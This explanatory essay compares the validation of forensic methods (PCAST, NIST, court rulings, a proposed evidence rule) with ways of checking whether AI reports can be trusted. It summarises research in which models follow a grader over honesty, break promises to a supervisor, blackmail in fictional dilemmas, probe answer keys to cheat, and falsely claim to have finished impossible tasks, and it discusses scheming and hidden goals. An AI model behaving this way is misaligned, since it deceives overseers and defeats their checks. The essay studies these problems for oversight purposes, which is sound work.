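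In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was following its grader by changing what it believed the grader preferred. They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other learned the reverse. If each copy then used the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader. The researchers used training rather than stating the preferences in a prompt because a model given such a prompt might recognise the test and choose whatever it thought would look good.

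They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the model's choices changed much less over the run.

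The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If an overseer had tested the late version only when it believed that honesty earned a reward, they would have thought it more honest than the early version.

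To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They also tried it on a model that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tasks. On one feature of coding style, that model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

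The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. It also concerns how o3 chose to act rather than what it reported as fact. The researchers had to revise their invented documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if the method found nothing in a new model, the cause might be flawed documents. The result still matters for reports, because a model that tries to satisfy a grader will tend to write whatever the grader finds convincing when the grader cannot check its reports.

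### Better scores on the test, but not elsewhere

Training can also improve a test score without much improving what the test is meant to measure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including the blackmail scenario from Lynch and colleagues' experiment. Across three such tests, the model originally misbehaved 22% of the time.

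Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced this to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this training lowered it to about 1%. But misbehaviour did not fall in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

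Another set of training conversations, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better in the audits. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a similar success with a training method that AI agents had devised to reduce alignment failures such as deception. The method held up in a separate audit and on a model 4.5 times as large.

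Good behaviour can therefore carry over to new kinds of cases, sometimes surprisingly well. But the researchers could only tell which training carried over because they could score the audits. For questions in U, they would have had no way to choose between the two sets of examples.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Other researchers have studied whether skill carries over from easy questions to hard ones. In 2024 Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year, Sun and colleagues found that models trained to answer easy questions did not always do this well on hard ones, but that reward models, which rate answers, could apply what they had learned from easy questions to hard ones.

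Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, think these studies may have overestimated the effect, partly because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. They collected the answers of thousands of models to six sets of questions and used a formula from educational testing:

P(correct answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the two are equal, and an 88% chance when its ability is 2 points higher. The researchers found the values that best fitted all the answers, then sorted each set of questions into ten levels of difficulty.

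They trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training mostly improved results on nearby levels, and the gains shrank as the gap between levels widened. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse.

Human measures of difficulty did not reliably predict which problems were hard for the models. The number of steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems, but at −0.08 in another. An overseer has to select training questions that people can check, but those questions may not be easy for the model, and the overseer may misjudge how much they differ from the questions that matter.

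The models were small, and training on a mixture of levels might have worked better. The form of a question may also matter more than its difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most methods of training only on easy versions of a task also improved performance on hard versions. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the improvement was close to zero or negative. Training in two stages helped considerably in that case.

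All these experiments tested whether models could solve harder problems. A human simulator, however, would fail even though the system it reports on had already worked out the answer. How well skill carries over to harder problems is therefore not evidence about whether training produces human simulators.

### From weak supervisors to strong models

In a 2023 experiment at OpenAI, a weak model took the place of the human overseer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a weak model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included, and measured

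performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on labels from the weak model, its supervisor. The ceiling is the score the same strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

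On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. The method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

The student had avoided many of its supervisor's mistakes, which is evidence against the worry about human simulators. But Burns and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may never have learned what mistakes a much weaker model makes. Future models will probably know a lot about what people believe and where they err, so they could imitate a human supervisor much more easily. GPT-4 had also learned from text in which people performed tasks like these well, and knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to draw out.

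*Trust Functions* (2026) notes a persistent gap in earlier studies between weakly supervised students and models trained on correct answers, and proposes that students learn when to trust the supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments in which training on more of the supervisor's labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage. An overseer therefore cannot assume that more feedback will always help.

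In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared human researchers with AI agents on a task about chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

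The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see a score based on the correct answers each time, which an overseer could not offer for questions in U. They also found ways to cheat, such as changing a single answer to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. When the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, one worked for both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only for mathematics. A third method raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on a preference test by 0.5 points, which could have been chance.

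### Safety assessments built on uncertain judgements

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that depends heavily on this kind of carry-over. AI agents would do much of the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. They and human researchers would then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the risk looked low enough, developers would deploy that model and use it to help assess its successor. The assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

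Developers cannot safely test a very capable model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and models with planted goals, and judge how much the results reveal about the model they care about. There is no clear standard for this judgement, and people may get it systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. If AI developers make a comparable mistake, they may discover it only after deploying a dangerous model.

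Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose developers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies all give reassuring results. Each study would always give a reassuring result for a safe model, but only a third of the time for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, a scheming model has a (1/3)^10 chance, or about 1 in 59,000, of passing all ten, and the probability that this model is scheming falls to about 1 in 530,000.

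Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every one. The probability that the model is scheming then falls only to about 1.1%. Another hundred studies based on the same assumption would not reduce it further.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Their reasons include training for approval, shared errors, the volume of work, mistakes that look unfamiliar to people and arguments that nobody can follow. AI models already misreport their work. When researchers gave GPT-5.5 impossible programming tasks, in 29% of samples it falsely claimed to have finished. The researchers could count these false claims because they knew the tasks were impossible.

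This argument describes what could go wrong but does not establish how often it would. Supporters of the plan could reply that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, small failures will give developers time to correct their methods. This reply is reasonable if a stronger model's failures resemble those of weaker ones, but that is another assumption about carry-over.

Developers can train agents for research that people cannot judge by using an easier, related task. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it also becomes good at designing new ones. They could confirm this only if they could recognise a good design. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose using solved research problems to see which easier tasks lead to good results. They suggest using such problems to test debate as well. They would also test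 whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which requires handling correlated evidence. They also propose an experiment in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help.

### Answers that testers know and overseers do not

Developers can rule out some human simulators by testing them on questions that fool the overseer but not the tester. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person operate the vault and try to deceive another who is watching. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera. The operator plans a theft around weakness 9, while the observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the diamond is safe. If the operator writes the labels, a reporter that simulates the observer will get this case wrong.

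Evaluators have to report the score on questions that overseers get wrong separately from the overall score. If overseers are right about 95% of the questions in a test, a reporter that always repeats their beliefs will score 95%. On 20 questions that all the overseers got wrong, it would score zero, so even a few correct answers would show that a reporter was not always repeating their beliefs. The look-alike prints in the FBI's studies had the same advantage, because the answer key would still be correct even if they fooled every examiner.

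The method works only for facts that some tester knows. A reporter that simulated the best-informed person and checked for all 100 weaknesses would pass every test people could devise, but it would miss a theft that exploited undiscovered physics. Testers could use AI to extend their knowledge, but training might still give a model knowledge that nobody could extract and explain with reasonable effort.

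### Predictions that come true or fail

Later events sometimes reveal an answer that no tester has yet. If an AI system reports that a drug will work, a clinical trial can show whether it was right. The result does not depend on anyone's opinion, and it cannot be in the training data of a model trained before the trial.

But an accurate prediction does not always mean an honest report. The vault's AI system correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond, even when the diamond is gone. To test the reporter, someone has to open the vault and have a jeweller examine the stone. A prediction can help test the reporter's honesty only if its outcome depends on the hidden fact and eventually becomes visible.

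Outcomes can also be slow to arrive. By the rule for error-free tests, an overseer would need about 300 correct predictions in a row to show that fewer than 1% fail. If each took a year to resolve, the developer would probably have replaced the model before the results were in. The overseer can avoid the wait by asking the model to predict the results of research completed after its training cutoff, provided that it cannot look them up. Some predictions are too dangerous to test, such as a report that a model would behave well if it controlled a country's weapons.

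### Consistency checks

Contradictions can reveal an AI system's errors without the ground truth, as they did with bite-mark analysts. Suppose an overseer asks a reporter 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and separately asks the opposite of each one. If the reporter answers "yes" to both questions in a pair, or "no" to both, exactly one answer is wrong. If 120 pairs are contradictory, at least 120 of the 2,000 answers (6%) are wrong. In each of the other 880 pairs, the answers could both be right or both be wrong. The error rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 94%, and a reporter that never contradicted itself could be wrong every time.

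Consistency checks can still expose a human simulator that hasn't learned to keep its reports consistent. For example, a thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera in two nearly identical thefts, with the picture later tearing in only one of them. The simulator would report a theft only in the case where the picture tore. Someone comparing the two reports might reasonably ask why a torn picture should affect whether the diamond was stolen. But Christiano and colleagues warn that if developers train the reporter to pass checks like this, it may learn to give consistent reports rather than true ones.

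Consistency can also help in training when the overseer has some other evidence about which answers are right. One method that the agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' experiment developed recovered 93% of the performance gap. It searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that gave consistent verdicts when the order of two answers was swapped. This pattern could divide the verdicts into two groups but not show which group was correct, so the method chose the version that agreed more often with the weak supervisor. This works if the supervisor is right more than half the time, but on questions that reliably fool the supervisor, the method would choose the wrong version.

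## Independent reviews and the decision to rely on a method

A judge ruling on a forensic method is unlikely to read every study of it, or to notice that a study's design left examiners few chances to make a mistake. In a foundational validity review, reviewers do this work for the judge. They define the method, collect the studies, set aside the badly designed ones, and explain what the rest establish and for which cases.

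The definition must be narrow. In its 2017 addendum, PCAST distinguished between deciding that a size 12 Adidas Supernova Classic made a shoeprint and deciding that one particular pair did. An examiner could be excellent at the first task and poor at the second, so each needs its own tests.

Some firearms studies show why reviewers cannot simply combine the results of every study they find. In a closed-set test, the gun that fired each bullet is always among the guns provided, so an examiner can answer correctly by choosing the closest match. The test never includes the case most dangerous to an innocent gun owner, in which the gun that fired the bullet is missing. According to PCAST, closed-set studies underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a factor of 100.

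### Three sets of reviewers

In 2009, at Congress's request, the National Research Council published the first broad review, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The review also covered training, funding and the organisation of laboratories, so it had limited room to work out error rates. It recommended a new federal agency, independent of police and prosecutors, to oversee the field, but Congress never created one.

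PCAST's 2016 report covered only seven methods but judged each against explicit criteria. It wanted studies with many examiners and realistic samples, a plan of analysis fixed in advance, organisers with no stake in the outcome, and data that other scientists could inspect. It also wanted more than one group to have obtained similar results. PCAST summarised its verdicts in the addendum:

| Method | Verdict |
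|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Clear evidence of validity |
| Fingerprints | Clear evidence of validity |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Evidence for a limited range of samples |
| Linking ammunition to a specific gun | Fell short, with only one suitable study |
| Linking a shoeprint to a specific shoe | No supporting studies |
| Bite marks | No supporting studies |
| Microscopic hair comparison | No supporting studies |

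These verdicts describe the evidence in 2016. Researchers have since run several more studies of firearms examiners. When PCAST wrote the addendum, researchers at West Virginia University were running the first study of whether examiners could link shoeprints to specific shoes.

NIST reviews one method at a time. It publishes a draft, invites comments and then revises the draft, which is thorough but slow. Its review of DNA mixtures appeared in draft in 2021 and in final form in December 2024. By then, NIST had also begun a review of firearms examination but had not published it. Its 2025 publication on bullet comparisons interprets a single experiment and does not review the field.

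### The dispute over error rates

The Justice Department attacked PCAST's report on the day it came out. It said PCAST had overlooked "numerous published research studies" that seemed to meet its criteria, and that this discredited the report. PCAST asked the department and others to name the studies. Twenty-six parties responded, citing more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. In late December the department told PCAST it had no additional studies to suggest.

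Other critics questioned whether such studies were necessary. The FBI complained that PCAST had created its own criteria for validity, and many forensic organisations argued that other evidence could establish that a method works. They pointed to research on how much fingerprints, shoes or hair vary, to examiners' experience, and to training, certification and accreditation. PCAST agreed that these were valuable but replied that none of them shows how often examiners get the right answer, and none of the organisations had identified another way to find out.

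In the hair examiners' reply, an expert committee conceded that "an error rate for microscopic hair comparison is not currently known" but denied that this made the discipline any less scientific, citing a century of anthropological research on differences in hair. That research gives a reason to think hair comparison might work, but a juror needs to know how often examiners match hairs from different people. PCAST therefore concluded that hair comparison lacked a scientific foundation.

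Fingerprint specialists compared their work to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience when they have no good studies. PCAST rejected the comparison because a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and no law requires a doctor's decisions to rest on "reliable principles and methods".

In January 2021 the Department of Justice published a longer reply. The department rejected PCAST's claims that comparing patterns is a form of measurement, that only studies meeting a fixed set of criteria can validate a method, and that only black-box studies can establish error rates. Against the first claim, it cited an international dictionary of measurement, in which measurement does not apply to properties without a magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. The department argued that standards from the science of measurement do not govern fingerprint examiners'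 work, because examiners compare features by eye and report their conclusions in words.

The department may be right about the word "measurement", but error rates are still necessary. Someone can test whether people name paint colours correctly without treating colour as a quantity. A black-box study tests fingerprint examiners in the same way, by counting how many of their answers are correct.

The department's legal argument is stronger. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a judge may consider an expert's personal knowledge and experience when deciding whether testimony is reliable. The official commentary on Rule 702 also says that experience is the main basis for much reliable testimony in some fields. A court can therefore lawfully admit evidence that PCAST would call scientifically unproven. PCAST left decisions about admissibility to the courts. For firearms,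 its addendum let judges decide whether one good study and several imperfect ones met the legal standard, and asked only that they ensure error rates were properly reported.

An imperfect study can still be useful. Stephen Bunch, a former FBI firearms examiner, reanalysed a small experiment he had helped run. Its design let examiners compare several items at once, which can give them hints about the answers. Bunch estimated how many of the comparisons were independent and used that estimate to calculate that the false positive rate was probably no higher than 4.3%. The equivalent limit from the one study that PCAST accepted was 2.2%. A reviewer could reasonably give Bunch's figure some weight while treating it as less reliable than the figure from the accepted study.

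Fingerprint specialists also worried that if only black-box studies counted, those studies would use up the money for research on how examiners reach their decisions. PCAST largely agreed where black-box studies had already shown a method to be reliable, and thought more money should then go towards objective methods. A field with an untested subjective method could also stop using it in court and develop an objective one instead.

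In 2023 the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, the law professor David Faigman and the neuroscientist Thomas Albright proposed four guidelines that combine some of these kinds of evidence. Under these guidelines, reviewers should ask whether the theory behind a method is plausible, whether the research is well designed and resembles real cases, whether other researchers can reproduce the results, and whether there is a valid way to reason from group results to an individual case. The guidelines resemble those that epidemiologists use to decide whether one thing causes another, and they do not set a threshold that a method must meet.

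The fourth guideline matters because an average error rate can hide large differences, as it did in the 2025 fingerprint study. AI systems pose a similar problem, because a developer can measure one model's average error rate very precisely, but an overseer still has to decide whether that rate applies to an unusual question.

### What the courts did

Most American courts kept admitting the methods that PCAST had criticised, though some judges limited what firearms examiners could say. By 2021 the Department of Justice had counted ten opinions that cited PCAST to support restrictions on firearms evidence, and it gave this as a reason for publishing its reply.

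Courts restricted firearms examiners' testimony to different degrees. In *Williams v. United States* (2019), the highest court in Washington, D.C., ruled that an examiner should not have testified without qualification that a particular gun had fired a bullet. Later that year, in *United States v. Tibbs*, a trial judge in the same city let an examiner say only that a gun could not be excluded. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court voted 4–3 to overturn a murder conviction because an examiner had attributed bullets to the defendant's gun without qualification. The examiner could have said that the marks were consistent with that gun. The same year, a judge in Chicago excluded an examiner's comparison in *People v. Winfield*.

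Softer wording helps only if jurors notice it. In experiments by Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, most changes to an examiner's wording had little effect on mock jurors' verdicts, but the jurors convicted less often when the examiner said only that the gun could not be excluded.

Bite-mark evidence shows how long a correction can take. Louisiana's supreme court ruled in Jimmie Duncan's favour in June 2026, 17 years after the National Research Council's review and almost ten years after PCAST's.

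Many federal judges had been leaving weaknesses in an expert's methods for the jury to consider instead of ruling on them under Rule 702. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules of evidence, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the committee amended the rule in 2023 partly for this reason. The rule now says explicitly that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet its requirements.

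### A proposed rule for AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to experts, including those who use AI. It does not clearly apply when a witness with no expertise repeats an AI system's output. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. No existing rule squarely prevents such testimony, according to the abstract of Bellin's article in Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

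In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The original version covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert witness (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). If the evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person, it would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. It would have to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments.

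Lawyers disagreed about almost every part of the proposal. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it in February 2026, explaining in its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often works like expert testimony. The criminal defence lawyers' association NACDL (2026) urged the committee to pause and consider how the rule would affect defendants. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, "machine-generated evidence" included any computer printout.

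Other critics feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead, which would leave out most printouts. A few people told the committee there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

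The committee redrafted the rule for its meeting on 7 May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. The new definition is broad enough that it arguably covers a thermostat, because it includes any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" towards goals that people have set.

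The draft commentary, which Furman reproduces, covers many of the same questions as PCAST. Judges should consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether its output can be reproduced or audited, and whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated it. They should also consider whether the opposing side and independent evaluators have access to it, for example through research licences.

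Under the commentary, judges would generally exclude output from a system that nobody can explain, unless a party showed, for example through validation studies, that the system rarely makes mistakes. PCAST treated fingerprint examiners in much the same way. The exception may matter more than the rule for language models, because an expert can describe how developers trained a model but usually cannot explain how it reached a particular answer.

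A party can cross-examine a human expert but not an AI system. The commentary suggests that opponents could instead present reports, data and expert testimony, or show that the system has contradicted itself. Judges could also warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

The committee decided in May not to publish the new draft for comment. In its report to the committee above it, for a meeting on 3 and 4 June, it recommended no action on the rule until technology experts had examined it in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Developers will probably have replaced today's models several times by then, which is a reason to base the rule on evidence of reliability rather than on any particular technology.

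The autumn meeting took place in Boston on 15 October. One purpose, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, was to decide whether the rule was needed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on a separate draft rule about deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made fakes. A policy lawyer from OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI-generated images. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

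Bellin would treat statements by AI systems as hearsay. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them, with many exceptions for statements that seem trustworthy. The committee thought the rule a poor fit for AI because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court. Under Bellin's proposal, the police officer could not quote ChatGPT unless an exception applied. But a judge deciding whether an AI statement was trustworthy enough to admit would still need to know how often the system was wrong.

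### Who reviews claims about AI

AI reports have no established equivalent of the National Research Council, PCAST or NIST reviews. Developers publish most of the evidence about their own models. As the maker of TrueAllele did, they have the best access and the greatest stake in the results.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, are government institutes with no models to sell. They test some leading models under agreements with the developers, mostly looking for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for weaknesses in safeguards. These tests are valuable, but testing whether a model can break into a network does not show whether its summary of 1,500 papers is accurate.

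Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research come closer to examining whether overseers can trust what a model says and does. They rely on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can choose not to invite it back. Academic researchers can publish what they like but can usually study only openly released models or whatever a company offers to the public.

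PCAST wanted people with no stake in the results to run or oversee validation studies. It still accepted the FBI's fingerprint study, although the FBI employs fingerprint examiners and testifies about their work. The FBI had worked with an outside organisation, Noblis, and published its methods and results in enough detail for critics to recalculate the error rates. An AI developer's own study could earn similar trust if an outside group set the questions, kept the answers from the developer and published the scores whatever they were.

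Confidential evidence is harder to handle. NIST's DNA reviewers declined to look at laboratories' private data, whereas METR examined Anthropic's confidential records and accepted redactions. The compromise was reasonable, because METR would otherwise have had little to assess. But readers have to trust METR's assessment of evidence they cannot see, and NIST did not want to ask for that kind of trust.

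Reviewers could avoid part of this problem by testing an AI system on their own cases. They can find out how often the system is wrong without the company's internal records, as long as they have access to the version that people will use and questions that the company has not seen. They can then publish the questions, answers and scores, and write new questions for the next test.

### A review of reports about hidden goals

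Suppose a government wanted to know whether it could rely on an AI auditor's reports about hidden goals in other models. The reviewers would first define the method as a particular auditor, with fixed instructions, tools and time limits, examining a specified kind of model. On AuditBench an auditor gets ten guesses, but here it would have to name one goal, report that it had found none, or answer "inconclusive".

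The reviewers would then collect the existing studies, such as AuditBench and the experiment with four human teams. Neither included models without a planted goal, so the reviewers would have no false positive rate to report.

The reviewers could conclude from this evidence that AI auditors can find some planted goals. PCAST's reason for rejecting hair comparison would prevent them from concluding that an auditor's accusation is reliable. They would also have to state that the experiments provide little evidence about goals that arise by accident during ordinary training.

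The review should then specify the missing test, which would use about 300 models that have no hidden goals and were made in different ways. A second group would need to repeat the test with its own models. The reviewers should report results separately for each way of planting a goal, since auditors found goals planted in some ways far more easily than others.

They should also work out how likely a model is to have a hidden goal, given what the auditor reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in 100 has a hidden goal, and that the auditor flags 40% of those models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 99, so only about 29% of the flagged models would have a hidden goal. It would clear 9,861 models, of which 60 would have a hidden goal. A clean report would therefore lower the chance that a model has a hidden goal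 only from 1% to about 0.6%.

The review would also need an expiry date. NIST took three years to turn its draft on DNA mixtures into a final report, but a developer may replace an AI auditor within months. The reviewers could instead approve a test procedure and have an independent laboratory repeat it, with new models, whenever the auditor or its tools change.

The government would still decide whether to rely on the auditor. PCAST noted that an acceptable error rate depends on how people will use the result, and it did not address the use of forensic methods in police investigations. An auditor whose accusations are right 29% of the time could be very useful for choosing which models to investigate further. But if the government were deciding whether to let a model run a power grid, a clean report from the auditor would add little to what it already knew.
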